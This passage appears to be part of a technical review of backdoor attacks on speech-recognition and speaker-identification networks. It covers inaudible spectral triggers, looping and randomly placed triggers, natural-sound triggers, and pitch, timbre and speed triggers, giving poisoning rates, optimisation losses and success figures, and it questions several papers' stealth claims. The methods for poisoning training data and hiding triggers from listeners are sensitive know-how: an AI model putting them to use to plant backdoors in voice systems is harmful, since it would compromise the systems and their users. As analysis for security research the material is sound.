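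The published formula does not account for overlap between neighbouring frames, which means that a pattern designed in a spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. Stripes also have negative parts, whereas spectrogram magnitudes cannot be negative. The spectrogram of $\tau$ therefore only approximates the design, with some energy outside the 800 chosen components. This does not harm the attack, since the attacker adds $\tau$ to the recordings as a waveform and the network learns whatever pattern that sound produces. However, the final trigger is less closely tied to the heatmap than the step-by-step description suggests.

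The trigger is a fixed sound that the attacker adds to speech, $T(x)=x+\tau$, like the tones in the previous section. Hammoud and Ghanem could overwrite the chosen components of an image with their own values, but an attacker who plays a sound into a room can only add to what is already there.

Adding a sound also has an untidy effect on the spectrogram. Let $X$ be the speech in one cell and $\Theta$ the trigger, both as complex numbers, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Where the speech is much stronger,

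$$|X+\Theta|\approx|X|+|\Theta|\cos\varphi.$$

The angle differs from one recording to the next, so in a loud cell the trigger sometimes raises the value and sometimes lowers it. A cell with almost no speech contains just $|\Theta|$. The network probably learns the trigger mainly from these quiet cells, which are common in a one-second recording of a single word.

In the data-poisoning setting, the attacker makes no further changes to the trigger except to place it randomly in each recording and, for the loudspeaker tests, to simulate room echoes. The attacker then relabels the altered files and waits for someone to train a model on them.

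### Extra terms when the attacker runs the training

In the outsourced-training setting, the attacker can adjust the trigger and the network together. The network's parameters minimise the usual two-part objective, with one loss on clean recordings and another, $L_b$, on triggered ones. The trigger itself minimises

$$L_b+0.5\,L_d+0.2\,L_h+L_s.$$

With $L_b$ alone, the trigger would tend to grow louder, because the network recognises louder triggers more easily. Zhang and colleagues add $L_d$ and $L_h$ to prevent this. The last term, $L_s$, makes the trigger work at different positions in the recording.

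$L_d$ is a spectral distortion loss that keeps the trigger from changing the sound of the speech. It compares each recording with and without the trigger using mel-cepstral distortion, a common measure of how much the overall spectral shapes of two pieces of speech differ.

$L_h$ takes account of human hearing, which is best at a few thousand hertz and much worse at very low frequencies. Zhang and colleagues take a standard hearing curve, normalise it and copy it across all the time frames, which gives an array $C$ the size of the spectrogram. The loss is

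$$L_h=\big\|S(\tau)\cdot(-C)\big\|.$$

It is meant to penalise energy where the ear is sensitive, so that the trigger moves to frequencies where people hear less well. The minus sign has no effect inside a norm, so the formula works as intended only if $C$ is large where hearing is good. Standard hearing curves are usually lowest there, because they plot the level a sound needs to be heard. The printed equation doesn't show whether $C$ was large or small at those frequencies in the experiments.

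They also do not report what happens when one of these terms is left out. The triggers from this setting were 11 to 65 decibels quieter than those from data poisoning in all twelve comparisons, but it is unclear how much each term contributed to the difference.

### Results on stored recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested three networks that recognise command words ("hotwords") and three that identify speakers. The hotword data were 15,076 recordings of 30 words from Speech Commands and 30,000 recordings of the ten digits from AudioMNIST. The speaker data were 8,526 recordings of 50 people from the VCTK corpus and recordings of the 60 people in AudioMNIST. Each recording lasted one second. The team trained the networks on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

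They poisoned about 5% of the training recordings, or some 600 files for Speech Commands. They say elsewhere that about 2% is enough, but the main results all use 5%. They used each label as the target in turn, and the published rates are averages over these runs, so the attack may have worked less well for a few targets.

The table gives their results on Speech Commands (first three rows) and VCTK (last three). The trigger-to-noise ratio compares the trigger's power with that of background noise, and is negative when the trigger is weaker.

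| Network | Clean accuracy without and with poisoning | Attack success rate, data poisoning | Trigger-to-noise ratio | Attack success rate, outsourced training | Trigger-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 73.75%, 72.46% | 99.67% | −22.1 dB | 99.33% | −72.5 dB |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 82.17%, 81.75% | 99.92% | −10.6 dB | 99.03% | −38.4 dB |
| ResNet | 91.71%, 90.45% | 99.92% | −24.8 dB | 99.82% | −81.1 dB |
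| DeepSpeaker | 97.02%, 96.17% | 99.82% | −30.1 dB | 99.94% | −95.5 dB |
| x-vector | 88.96%, 88.01% | 98.22% | −12.1 dB | 98.24% | −47.7 dB |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 95.69%, 94.21% | 99.52% | −24.6 dB | 99.21% | −56.9 dB |

Results on AudioMNIST were similar. Across both settings and all the datasets, the attack success rate was at least 98.22%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.72 percentage points, from 89.77% to 88.05% for x-vector with outsourced training.

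The recurrent network and x-vector take MFCCs, and the other four networks take spectrograms. In all eight combinations of dataset, task and setting, the network that took MFCCs had the loudest trigger of the three compared, a pattern Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. This fits the loss of fine detail in MFCCs, whose wider bands smooth away narrow stripes along the frequency axis. Differences in network design may also contribute, but x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN are of the same broad type, and their triggers still differed by 12.5 decibels on VCTK with data poisoning.

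#### Moving the heatmap and the trigger

An attacker who can only poison data doesn't know which network the victim will train, so Zhang and colleagues built triggers from one network's heatmap and tested them against another. The lowest attack success rate was 93.09% for hotword recognition and 82.19% for speaker recognition. The speaker result came from using an x-vector heatmap to attack DeepSpeaker. They attributed the drop to the two networks' different structures. The networks also take different inputs, with x-vector using MFCCs and DeepSpeaker using spectrograms.

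They justify moving heatmaps between models by citing Yin and colleagues for the claim that different models trained on the same data learn similar features. But Yin and colleagues' main finding was that heatmaps change a great deal with the training method. An image classifier trained in the normal way was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made the same kind of network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Developers of speech systems often add noise to their training data too. The transfer tests varied the network's architecture but apparently not the victim's training method, so they do not show how well a heatmap transfers to a noise-trained model. A poor match might not defeat the attack, because the victim's network is still trained on the trigger and can adapt to it.

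In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues made a trigger from Speech Commands and used it to poison AudioMNIST. The attack success rate on the small convolutional network was 84.75%, compared with 99.93% for a trigger made from AudioMNIST. They suggest that the trigger works across datasets because all speech shares some features, such as its frequency range and harmonics.

### Whether people can hear the triggers

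In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the triggers "completely inaudible". They infer this from the trigger-to-noise ratio,

$$R=10\log_{10}\frac{P_t}{P_n},$$

where $P_t$ is the power of the trigger and $P_n$ that of the environmental noise. Below 0 dB the trigger has less power than the noise, and they take this to mean that nobody can hear it. They do not report playing the triggers to listeners.

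The ratios they give are very different from one another.

| Trigger-to-noise ratio | Trigger power as a share of noise power | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| −3.54 dB | 44% | Headline figure, data poisoning |
| −7.71 dB | 17% | Headline figure, outsourced training |
| −10.6 dB | 8.7% | Loudest trigger in the data-poisoning results |
| −28.9 dB | 0.13% | Loudest trigger in the outsourced-training results |
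| −95.5 dB | 0.00000003% | Quietest trigger in the outsourced-training results |

The headline figure converts to $10^{-0.354}\approx0.44$, so the trigger has 44% of the noise power and may be audible. Even if it sounded exactly like the background hiss, switching it on would raise the total power by a factor of 1.44, or 1.6 decibels. Under good conditions, people can notice a change of about 1 decibel in a steady noise.

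Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the headline ratios are so much higher than the ones in their tables, and it is unclear what noise they measured against. Alongside the headline figures, they give ratios of 19.12 and 88.75 dB for two earlier attacks. Their loudspeaker tests took place in rooms with noise levels of 37 to 41 dB, so a trigger 88.75 dB above that would be at 126 to 130 dB, close to the threshold of pain. The noise in that comparison must have been far weaker than in a normal room.

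The lowest ratios are odd for a different reason. A network can detect a signal weaker than the noise by combining evidence from the whole recording. For a known signal in noise that is equally strong at all frequencies, an ideal detector improves the power ratio by a factor equal to the number of samples, which is 16,000 for a one-second recording at 16 kHz. At −20 dB, the trigger has 1% of the noise power, so the detector ends up with a ratio of $16{,}000\times0.01=160$, and detection is easy. At −81.1 dB, the figure for the ResNet, the detector ends up with a ratio of about 0.0001, which is far too low for reliable detection. Yet the attack succeeded 99.82% of the time. The stored recordings probably contained much less noise than Zhang and colleagues used to calculate the ratio, or at least had almost none at some frequencies. We can therefore infer little from the −81.1 dB figure about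 how well the trigger would hide, or work, in a noisy room.

#### Why less power than the noise can still be audible

The ear works like a set of filters rather than comparing total powers, so noise mostly hides sounds close to it in frequency. Around 1 kHz, each filter is about 160 Hz wide. Suppose the background noise is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz and the trigger is a 1 kHz tone 15 dB below the total noise power. The tone's power is 3.2% of the total noise power, but only 2% of the noise falls within the filter around 1 kHz. The tone is therefore 1.6 times as powerful as the noise in that filter, and a listener would normally hear it.

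The 2024 triggers are spread over more frequencies than a tone, which makes them harder to hear at the same total power. But four of the twelve in the data-poisoning results were above −15 dB, so the margin is not always large. Zhang and colleagues say they keep the trigger below the noise at every frequency. That would be much better evidence that it is inaudible, but they report only one ratio for all frequencies combined, which cannot confirm it.

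The ratio was averaged over a short period, such as the first 0.2 seconds, so a trigger that was quiet at first and louder later would score well. A trigger with a brief click might also score well, because averaging spreads the click's power over the whole period, while a listener hears it as a separate event.

Background noise also varies. The trigger is meant to go unnoticed in places such as hotel rooms and confidential offices. If a trigger has a trigger-to-noise ratio of −3.54 dB in an office, playing it at the same volume in a room 10 decibels quieter raises the ratio to about +6.5 dB, which is more than four times the power of the noise. Someone checking the training files can hear the trigger even more easily, because they can use headphones, turn up the volume and replay the pauses.

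None of this shows that people can hear the triggers. Triggers 60 or 90 dB below any ordinary background would almost certainly be inaudible. Only a listening test could show whether people can hear the louder ones, especially at the headline figure of −3.54 dB. A simple test would play two versions of a recording and ask which one contains the trigger. If listeners were right about half the time, they would be guessing.

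#### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or tested these triggers on listeners. Xiong and colleagues mention low-energy frequency-domain triggers as earlier work, but include none among the six attacks they compare with their own. For their own attack, they rely on three programs that predict how people would rate speech quality. These predictions are better evidence than a power ratio because they depend on how the speech sounds, but a listener might notice a trigger without finding the recording any worse.

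Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) did use human listeners in *GhostWord*, but to evaluate a different trigger. They lay a burst of noise lasting about 0.4 seconds over a single word so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as a different word. The burst is at least 22 decibels below the speech, which means it has at most 0.6% of the speech's power. They chose this limit so that the word would still sound the same to a person, and say that the listening evaluation confirmed this. The limit compares the trigger with the speech rather than the background, so it is not a trigger-to-noise ratio in Zhang and colleagues' sense. The result tells us little about the 2024 triggers, which keep playing in the pauses, where no speech covers them.

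## Audio triggers that work at any position in a recording

An attacker who plays a sound into a room cannot choose where in the recording it will occur. In *Audio-Domain Position-Independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers*, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a backdoor with a 0.1-second bird chirp that always started 0.05 seconds into the training recording. The attack success rate was 98% when the chirp started at the same point in the test recordings, but between 1% and 5% at five other positions.

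One second of sound at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples and the chirp has 1,600, so the chirp can start at any of 16,000 − 1,600 + 1 = 14,401 points. The attacker had trained for one of them, but does not need to train for each one, because moving a sound by a few samples barely changes its spectrogram. If the frames are 128 samples apart, the chirp can move by only about 113 whole frames. A few hundred poisoned files with the chirp in different places could cover most of that range.

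### Why a moved trigger fails

A convolutional network slides the same small filters along the whole recording, so a chirp produces much the same response wherever it occurs, only earlier or later. Position starts to matter in the layers that follow. Let $a_{m,c}$ be the response of filter $c$ at time step $m$ (ignoring the frequency axis). Many command recognisers put all these responses into one long list and give each its own weight. The score for the target label is then

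$$z=\sum_m\sum_c w_{m,c}\,a_{m,c}.$$

If the chirp always falls at step 2 in the poisoned files, training adjusts the weights for step 2. Those files don't cause the same change at step 40, so a chirp there has little effect on the score.

Other networks average each filter's response over time before applying any weights, which is called global average pooling. With $M$ time steps, the score becomes

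$$z=\sum_c w_c\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m a_{m,c}\right),$$

and one weight per filter serves every position.

Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, compared networks with and without global average pooling. Their trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds, placed at the beginning, middle or end of Speech Commands recordings. In a large convolutional network without global average pooling, the backdoor worked only if the tone was in the same place in training and testing. With it, the backdoor worked in all three places and required no more poisoned files.

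The result did not hold for a small network, where pooling removed 92% of the parameters. On the 30-word dataset, that network could no longer learn the backdoor, even at the trained position. With ten words, pooling raised the attack's success rate when the tone moved but lowered it when the tone stayed in place. Averaging also dilutes a short trigger, since a 0.15-second tone supplies only about 15% of a one-second average. The researchers conclude that pooling rarely makes a trigger work at any position without a drawback. An attacker who only poisons the training data also does not choose the network, so cannot add pooling to it.

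### Optimising the model and the trigger together

In Shi and colleagues' solution, which belongs to the outsourced-training setting, the attacker adjusts the trigger $g$ along with the network's parameters $\theta$. In outline, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\! L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{x\in P}\Big[L(f_\theta(x+g_\tau),y_t)+\alpha\,\|h_\theta(x+g_a)-h_\theta(x+g_b)\|^2\Big]+\beta\,\|\mathrm{Spec}(g)-\mathrm{Spec}(e)\|^2.$$

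$P$ is the set of poisoned recordings, $g_\tau$ is the trigger starting at sample $\tau$, and $h_\theta$ is the network's internal representation of a recording. $\mathrm{Spec}$ is the spectrogram, and $e$ is an everyday sound such as a bird chirp. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. The squared distances are a simplification.

The first two losses are the usual ones, except that the attacker draws a new random $\tau$ in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Over 100 epochs, a single poisoned recording therefore contains the trigger at up to 100 different positions. An attacker who can only poison data must choose one position for each file before handing it over.

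The optimisation also changes $g$. If the chirp were fixed, only the network could adapt. Changing the chirp as well can bring it closer to a sound that the network detects easily at any position in the recording.

The term with $\alpha$ penalises any difference between the network's internal representations when the trigger starts at $a$, during speech, and when it starts at $b$, during silence. Without this term, a network could do fairly well by learning only what the trigger looks like in silence, because much of a one-second recording of a short word is silent. That would not help where speech distorts the trigger's spectrogram.

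The term with $\beta$ keeps the trigger's spectrogram close to that of the everyday sound. Without it, the optimisation might turn the chirp into a noise that works well as a trigger but sounds suspicious. "Unnoticeable" in the title therefore means that a listener would take the trigger for an ordinary sound. Lan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both class it as audible.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on six models, adding the trigger to each stored recording at 100 random positions. The attack success rate was about 99% to 100%. In a separate test of how speech affects the trigger, the success rate stayed above 92.6% when the trigger fell inside the spoken word. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for the attack to work. They also tested the attack through loudspeakers.

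This is a large improvement on 1% to 5%, but the failed baseline used 0.5% poisoned data, a single trigger position and an unoptimised chirp. The full method changed all three, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement. The cause matters for judging the threat, because anyone who can upload files to a dataset can vary a trigger's position, but optimising the trigger and the model together requires control of the training.

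### Plain clicks at random positions

Fortier and colleagues tried random placement without any optimisation. Their triggers were 220-millisecond clicks from objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice. They attacked speaker identification on VoxCeleb2, a collection with 5,994 speakers, in the data-poisoning setting. For each target speaker, they chose one click and a separate group of other speakers, added the click at random positions to 20% of that group's recordings, and relabelled those recordings as the target.

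With one target, poisoning 1,062 recordings, or 0.85% of the training data, gave an attack success rate of 97.49%. Clean accuracy was 92.14%, compared with 92.17% for a clean model. So an ordinary sound at random positions can work as a trigger with less than half the poisoning rate that Shi and colleagues found sufficient.

The clicks were easier for the network to learn because they were loud and because the network, ECAPA-TDNN, pools its responses over time. The clicks matched the average volume of the training recordings. In another test, where their volume varied by up to 3 decibels either way during training, the success rate was 93.32% for the loudest clicks and 84.83% for the quietest. The pooling gives some moments more weight than others, but it may still have given the network some position independence by design. Fortier and colleagues did not train a version with the click at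 a fixed position, which would have shown how much random placement contributed.

They then tried to put as many as 50 backdoors into one model. The table gives the results with all clicks at the average speech volume.

| Targets | Poisoned recordings per click | Share of training data | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,062 | 0.85% | 97.49% | | 92.14% |
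| 5 | about 1,007 | 4.04% | 83.72% | 79.34%, 90.34% | 92.08% |
| 10 | about 1,015 | 8.15% | 72.29% | 53.75%, 93.82% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 1,035 | 16.63% | 75.40% | 53.16%, 93.32% | 91.56% |
| 50 | 414 | 16.63% | 65.98% | 50.33%, 93.20% | 91.05% |

In the abstract, Fortier and colleagues report targeting 50 speakers with success rates of up to 95.04%. That is the highest rate for any single target, reached in one of the four volume conditions. The average over all 50 targets was between 59.81% and 69.06%, depending on the condition.

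Each click had roughly 1,000 poisoned examples whether there was one target or 20, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the drop over that range, though it may explain part of the further drop at 50. The network also rarely confused the clicks, predicting another click's target in at most 0.35% of tests. Fortier and colleagues suggest that, as the number of clicks grows, the model may start to treat the weaker ones as noise, but they did not check this. The training procedure also added other noises to the recordings to make the model robust, which would encourage it to ignore background sounds.

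A further experiment used the same click for all 20 targets, so the network could not tell which target was correct. The average success rate fell to 5.08%, about what random guessing among the 20 would give. In another 94.71% of tests, the model output one of the other 19 targets, so the click sent it to one of the 20 targets 99.79% of the time. The network could therefore detect a plain click at random positions almost perfectly when 20,700 poisoned recordings contained it.

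Speaker verification was much harder to attack. For the model with 20 clicks, Fortier and colleagues paired each target with the most similar customer in a different dataset, and most pairs gave success rates below 20%. The rates above 90% came from a second model, for which they had chosen the 20 closest pairs, and some clicks failed even on that model. Most customers had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their nearest training speaker, whereas the successful attacks involved similarities above 0.80. Fortier and colleagues also report that Zhai and colleagues' method, which gives each cluster of voices its own tone, failed on VoxCeleb2.

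### A trigger that plays in a loop

Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by having the attacker play the trigger continuously. A recording that starts at an arbitrary moment then captures the end of one repetition and the beginning of the next. If the trigger has $P$ samples and the recording starts $s$ samples into it, the microphone picks up

$$\mathrm{roll}_s(g)[n]=g[(n+s)\bmod P].$$

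For example, a five-sample trigger (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) becomes (3, 4, 5, 1, 2) when $s=2$. The shift keeps every sample but changes their order.

To train the network to respond to the trigger at any position, the attacker rolls it by a random amount for each poisoned file, clips it to the file's length, and adds it to the speech, $\tilde x=x+\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{roll}(g))$. The attacker clips the trigger because some command recordings last less than a second, and speech software pads them to a standard length before they reach the network.

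A one-second trigger at 16 kHz has 16,000 possible shifts, slightly more than the 14,401 positions of the chirp. But a full-length recording contains the entire trigger at every shift, and some of it usually falls in the pauses around the word, whereas a 0.1-second trigger can land entirely on a loud vowel. The method suits a trigger that people cannot hear, because people in an office, for example, would soon notice a bird chirp that repeated every second.

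When the attacker also runs the training, Zhang and colleagues add the loss $L_s$:

$$L_s=\sum_{x\in P}\mathrm{MSE}\Big(Z(x+\mathrm{clip}(g)),\;Z(x+\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{roll}(g)))\Big).$$

$Z$ again stands for the network's raw scores, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two lists of them. The loss is small when rolling the trigger leaves the scores unchanged. It serves a similar purpose to the $\alpha$ term in Shi and colleagues' method, but it uses the final scores and compares two shifts of the trigger instead of comparing speech with silence.

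Zhang and colleagues say they need such measures because the attack weakened significantly when the test position differed from the training positions, even if the attacker had trained with various positions. They give no figures for this weakening. On stored recordings, the data-poisoning version, which rolls the trigger but has no $L_s$, succeeded about as often as the outsourced version, so the extra optimisation did not raise the success rate. Zhang and colleagues did not report results separately for different shifts, which would have shown more about the effect of position.

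### Optimising a trigger without access to the training

In *FlowMur*, Lan and colleagues look for a way to optimise the trigger without controlling the training. In their clean-label attack, the attacker has only the recordings of the target word and does not know which network the victim will use.

The attacker collects recordings of other words, combines them with those of the target word, and trains a surrogate model $f_{\text{sur}}$ to stand in for the victim's. The trigger $g$ has $l$ samples and each recording has $n$. The attacker looks for the trigger that makes the surrogate answer with the target word from any position:

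$$\min_{g}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{sur}}}\;\sum_{\tau=0}^{n-l}L(f_{\text{sur}}(x+g_\tau),\,y_t),\qquad |g[i]|\le\epsilon.$$

For each recording, the attacker picks one $\tau$ at random, because computing the inner sum would mean testing thousands of positions. The attacker then adjusts the trigger slightly to reduce the loss and clips any sample above $\epsilon$ before moving to the next recording. Lan and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 passes through the data. They keep the surrogate's parameters fixed, whereas Shi and colleagues change the model and the trigger together.

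The attacker then adds the trigger to the target-word files at random positions, scaling it for each file by

$$s=10^{-R/20}\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|g\|}.$$

$R$ is the ratio of speech energy to trigger energy in decibels. At the attack's usual setting of 30 dB, the speech has 1,000 times as much energy as the trigger. Because the ratio is fixed, louder recordings get louder triggers.

They tested this on ten words from Speech Commands, using the other 25 words as the attacker's data, and on eight Persian football terms such as "red card", using ten others as the attacker's data. The trigger was half as long as the recordings. They poisoned 70% of the target word's files. If all words are equally frequent, that is about 7% of the whole dataset with ten words and nearly 9% with eight. So the attacker needs little knowledge but alters a share of the dataset several times larger than in Shi and colleagues'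 attack.

The comparison with simpler triggers comes closest to separating the ingredients.

| Trigger | Position in the poisoned files | Attack success rate, Speech Commands | Attack success rate, football terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle | Fixed | 36.17% | 25.76% |
| Whistle | Random | 56.65% | 56.33% |
| Optimised sound | Random | 99.83% | 98.29% |

Random placement added 20 points on one dataset and 31 on the other, and replacing the whistle with an optimised sound added another 42 or 43. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean model's in every case. Lan and colleagues did not test an optimised sound at a fixed position, which would have completed the comparison.

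In Lan and colleagues' tests, an unoptimised sound at random positions succeeded a little over half the time, while Fortier and colleagues' single click succeeded 97.49% of the time. The gap is probably due to differences in volume and labelling. Fortier and colleagues' clicks were as loud as the speech, whereas Lan and colleagues' default setting makes the trigger much quieter than the speech. Fortier and colleagues also relabelled their files, which forces the network to use the click because nothing else in the recording points to the target speaker. In a clean-label attack, the spoken word already predicts the label, so the network can reach a low loss while ignoring the whistle. An attacker who can use a loud trigger and change labels probably needs only random placement. Optimisation becomes important when the trigger has to be quiet or the labels have to stay correct.

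The 99.83% success rate may not be due entirely to poisoning. Lan and colleagues optimise the trigger to fool a surrogate that has no backdoor, so it starts out as an adversarial perturbation and might fool the victim's model to some extent even without poisoned data. The natural control would be to add the same trigger to the inputs of an unpoisoned model, but the comparison above doesn't include this. The success rate did rise with the share of files poisoned, which suggests that the poisoning contributes something.

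Poisoning too many files exposes the attack. When all the target word's files contained the trigger, clean accuracy dropped sharply because the network had no clean examples of that word to learn from. The drop was smallest with the optimised trigger. The paper attributes this to the trigger's low volume and changing position, which leave different parts of the word intact in different files.

Lan and colleagues also asked people to listen to the recordings, which neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had done. Asked whether each recording was clean or suspicious, participants judged 68% of the poisoned recordings and 78.4% of the unpoisoned ones clean. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that people do not easily notice the trigger, which is reasonable for someone checking a handful of files. But participants were more often suspicious of the poisoned recordings, so the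 trigger was not completely imperceptible. Someone checking hundreds of files could notice that one word attracted more suspicion than the rest.

### Sounds that occur without the attacker

The whistle in that comparison comes from Xin, Lyu and Ma's *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2023). They wanted triggers that might occur in daily life, such as rain, whistles and birdsong, so that the backdoor could activate without the attacker present.

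The experiments used ten words from Speech Commands (22,384 recordings), with 5% of the recordings poisoned and relabelled. With triggers as long as the recordings, the attack success rate was 99.22% to 99.94% on a convolutional network and 96.13% to 99.97% on an LSTM. The rate still exceeded 90% when the trigger was 0.1 seconds of rain, and 85% when it was rain at a tenth of its original amplitude. When the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels, 1,000 of them were enough to exceed 90% on the convolutional network, but the LSTM needed more poisoned recordings.

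(They also tried a 21 kHz tone, which succeeded only 14.58% and 2.45% of the time because the dataset was sampled at 16 kHz.)

In all of Xin and colleagues' digital tests, the trigger began at the first sample of the recording. This probably doesn't matter for a full second of rain, which sounds much the same throughout and fills the recording wherever it starts. Position is more likely to matter for a 0.1-second bird call, since Shi and colleagues' chirp shows that a short trigger can fail badly when it moves. Xin and colleagues' claim that natural sounds will activate the backdoor automatically is therefore much better supported for steady sounds than for brief ones. Their one test with a live natural sound used cicadas, recorded along with people's voices in summer. The success rate remained high, but cicadas, like rain, make a more or less continuous sound.

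Lan and colleagues describe the attack in *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) as one where the attacker picks the sound most likely to occur around the target system, to raise the chance that the backdoor will activate without anyone playing anything. But they note that the attacker needs extensive access to the training data and may have to wait a long time for the sound to occur.

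A more common trigger sound shortens the wait for it to occur naturally but makes the backdoor easier to find. If rain turns every command into "off", the owner may notice the first time it rains, even if the model did well on a test set recorded indoors. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and give thunder as an example of a trigger that is harder to detect because it is rare. An attacker who plays the sound deliberately can avoid the trade-off by choosing one that almost never occurs naturally.

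## Triggers made by altering the speech itself

An attacker can also change the speech itself instead of adding a sound, for instance by raising its pitch or slowing it down. The trigger is then a transformation $S$ of the recording, so that $T(x)=S(x)$ instead of $T(x)=x+g$. In *Going in Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) describe such a trigger as a property of the recording, unlike a tone, which is a component added to it. A defender could in principle isolate and subtract a tone that is identical across recordings, but recordings with raised pitch share no such signal.

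Koffas and colleagues also point out that a network learns a backdoor best when the trigger occurs only in files with the target label. Ordinary speech doesn't contain a 21 kHz tone, but many people have high voices or talk slowly, and from their clean recordings the network learns that these properties don't indicate the target label. A more natural-sounding trigger is therefore harder to learn, because clean data are more likely to contain it already.

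### Pitch and timbre

In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried triggers based on pitch and on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch. Raising the pitch by $n$ semitones multiplies every frequency by $2^{n/12}$. They used five semitones, which raises a 120 Hz voice to about 160 Hz. For timbre, they ran each recording through a voice-conversion network, which keeps the words but changes the voice to another person's.

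The pitch attack also inserts a short high-pitched sound at the loudest point of the word, where the speech helps to hide it. Adding this sound raised the attack success rate on ten words from 73%–86%, depending on the network, to 90%–96%. A pitch shift of one semitone, which would be hard to notice, succeeded only 5% to 38% of the time.

They tested four networks on two sets of Speech Commands recordings, one with ten words (23,726 files) and one with 30 words (64,721 files). They poisoned 1% of the files and used "left" as the target. Across both sets, the full pitch attack succeeded 90.13% to 96.63% of the time and the timbre attack 92.32% to 99.61%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case.

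To measure stealth, they asked ten people whether five recordings from each attack sounded natural. The listeners said yes for 98% of the pitch recordings and all the timbre recordings. But the recordings were one-second words spoken by strangers, so the listeners could not know what the voices should sound like. Xiong and colleagues later applied the pitch attack to sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and scored the results with UTMOS, one of three programs they used to predict speech quality. On its five-point scale, clean speech averaged 4.08 and altered speech 1.29, with no altered recording above 3. A program's scores may differ from listeners' judgments, and the material was different, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 98% figure for anything longer than a word.

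The timbre attack can also put several backdoors in one model, each triggered by a different voice. When Cai and colleagues chose three voices that were as different as possible, the attack succeeded 92.77% to 97.78% of the time, compared with 87.65% to 92.34% for randomly chosen voices.

### Guitar effects, speed and padding

Koffas and colleagues used digital guitar effects as triggers in their JingleBack attack. Distortion flattens the peaks of the waveform, which adds overtones. A chorus effect adds a delayed copy of the signal, $x(t)+\alpha x(t-d)$. A phaser mixes the signal with a filtered copy, and the frequencies the filter blocks change over time. The researchers built six styles from these and other effects, then asked 30 people to identify the spoken words.

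| Style | Effects | Words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% |
| 0 | Pitch raised by 10 semitones | 71% |
| 1 | Distortion | 80% |
| 2 | Chorus | 89% |
| 3 | Raised pitch, distortion and chorus | 45% |
| 4 | Chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86% |
| 5 | Extra volume, high-pass filter and phaser | 86% |

They poisoned up to 1% of the 30-word Speech Commands dataset and trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM on it. The best combination of style and network reached a 96% attack success rate. The F1 score on clean data, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, fell by 0.24 points on average and 4.87 at worst.

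This listening test measures whether people can still understand the word, not whether they would notice anything odd. When Cai and colleagues asked their own listeners about style 3, nobody called any of the recordings natural. Even without a backdoor, styles 0 and 3 caused models to misclassify about 70% of recordings, though not necessarily as the target word.

Changing the speed is less conspicuous. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) edit the spectrogram, copying some frames to slow the speech down or merging neighbouring frames to speed it up. A vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into sound, then rebuilds the waveform. The pitch stays the same because each frame keeps its frequencies. They adjust the silence around the word so that the file keeps its original length. They report a very high attack success rate at a low poisoning rate,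 and measure stealth by checking the voice with a speaker-verification system and the words with a speech recogniser.

If every poisoned file has been through a vocoder and no clean file has, the network may learn to recognise the vocoder's artefacts instead of the rhythm. Timbre triggers could have the same problem, but the three-voice experiment is partial evidence against it. The same converter produced all three triggers, so the network could not have distinguished the three targets by the converter's artefacts alone.

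In *Speed Master* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues attacked speaker identification in two ways. In "speed" mode, they play the recording at 0.8 times its normal rate, which also lowers every frequency by 20%. In "tempo" mode, they cut the recording into overlapping pieces, space them differently and blend the joins, so the pitch stays the same. They tested two networks, ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3, on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. Speed mode succeeded at least 98.87% of the time with 0.6% of the data poisoned, and tempo mode at least 98.72% with 2%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by at most 0.67 points. On UTMOS, an automatic measure of speech quality, 974 clean recordings scored above 3, compared with 913 after the tempo change and 751 after the speed change.

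Ye and colleagues argue that the trigger is hard to detect because people naturally vary how fast they speak. But the network has probably learned something narrower than slow speech, since otherwise it should misidentify slow talkers, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In speed mode, it may have learned to recognize an empty frequency band. Slowing a recording sampled at 16 kHz to 0.8 times its rate lowers its highest frequency from 8 kHz to 6.4 kHz and leaves nothing above that, which is rare in clean recordings. If the network relies on this empty band, an attacker could not activate the backdoor just by talking slowly.

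The padding that fills out short recordings can also serve as a trigger. Xiong and colleagues re-tested PaddingBack, a 2024 attack based on such padding, with a trigger of 600 samples (37.5 milliseconds) in three-second recordings. The trigger barely affected predicted speech quality (3.99, compared with 4.08 for clean speech), but the attack's success rate ranged from 25.56% to 82.97%. Because the trigger occupies little more than 1% of the recording, it is much more like a short added sound than the other triggers in this section are.

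### Amplitude and frequency modulation

Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, presented in 2026, make the speech swell and fade. They multiply the waveform by a slowly varying factor,

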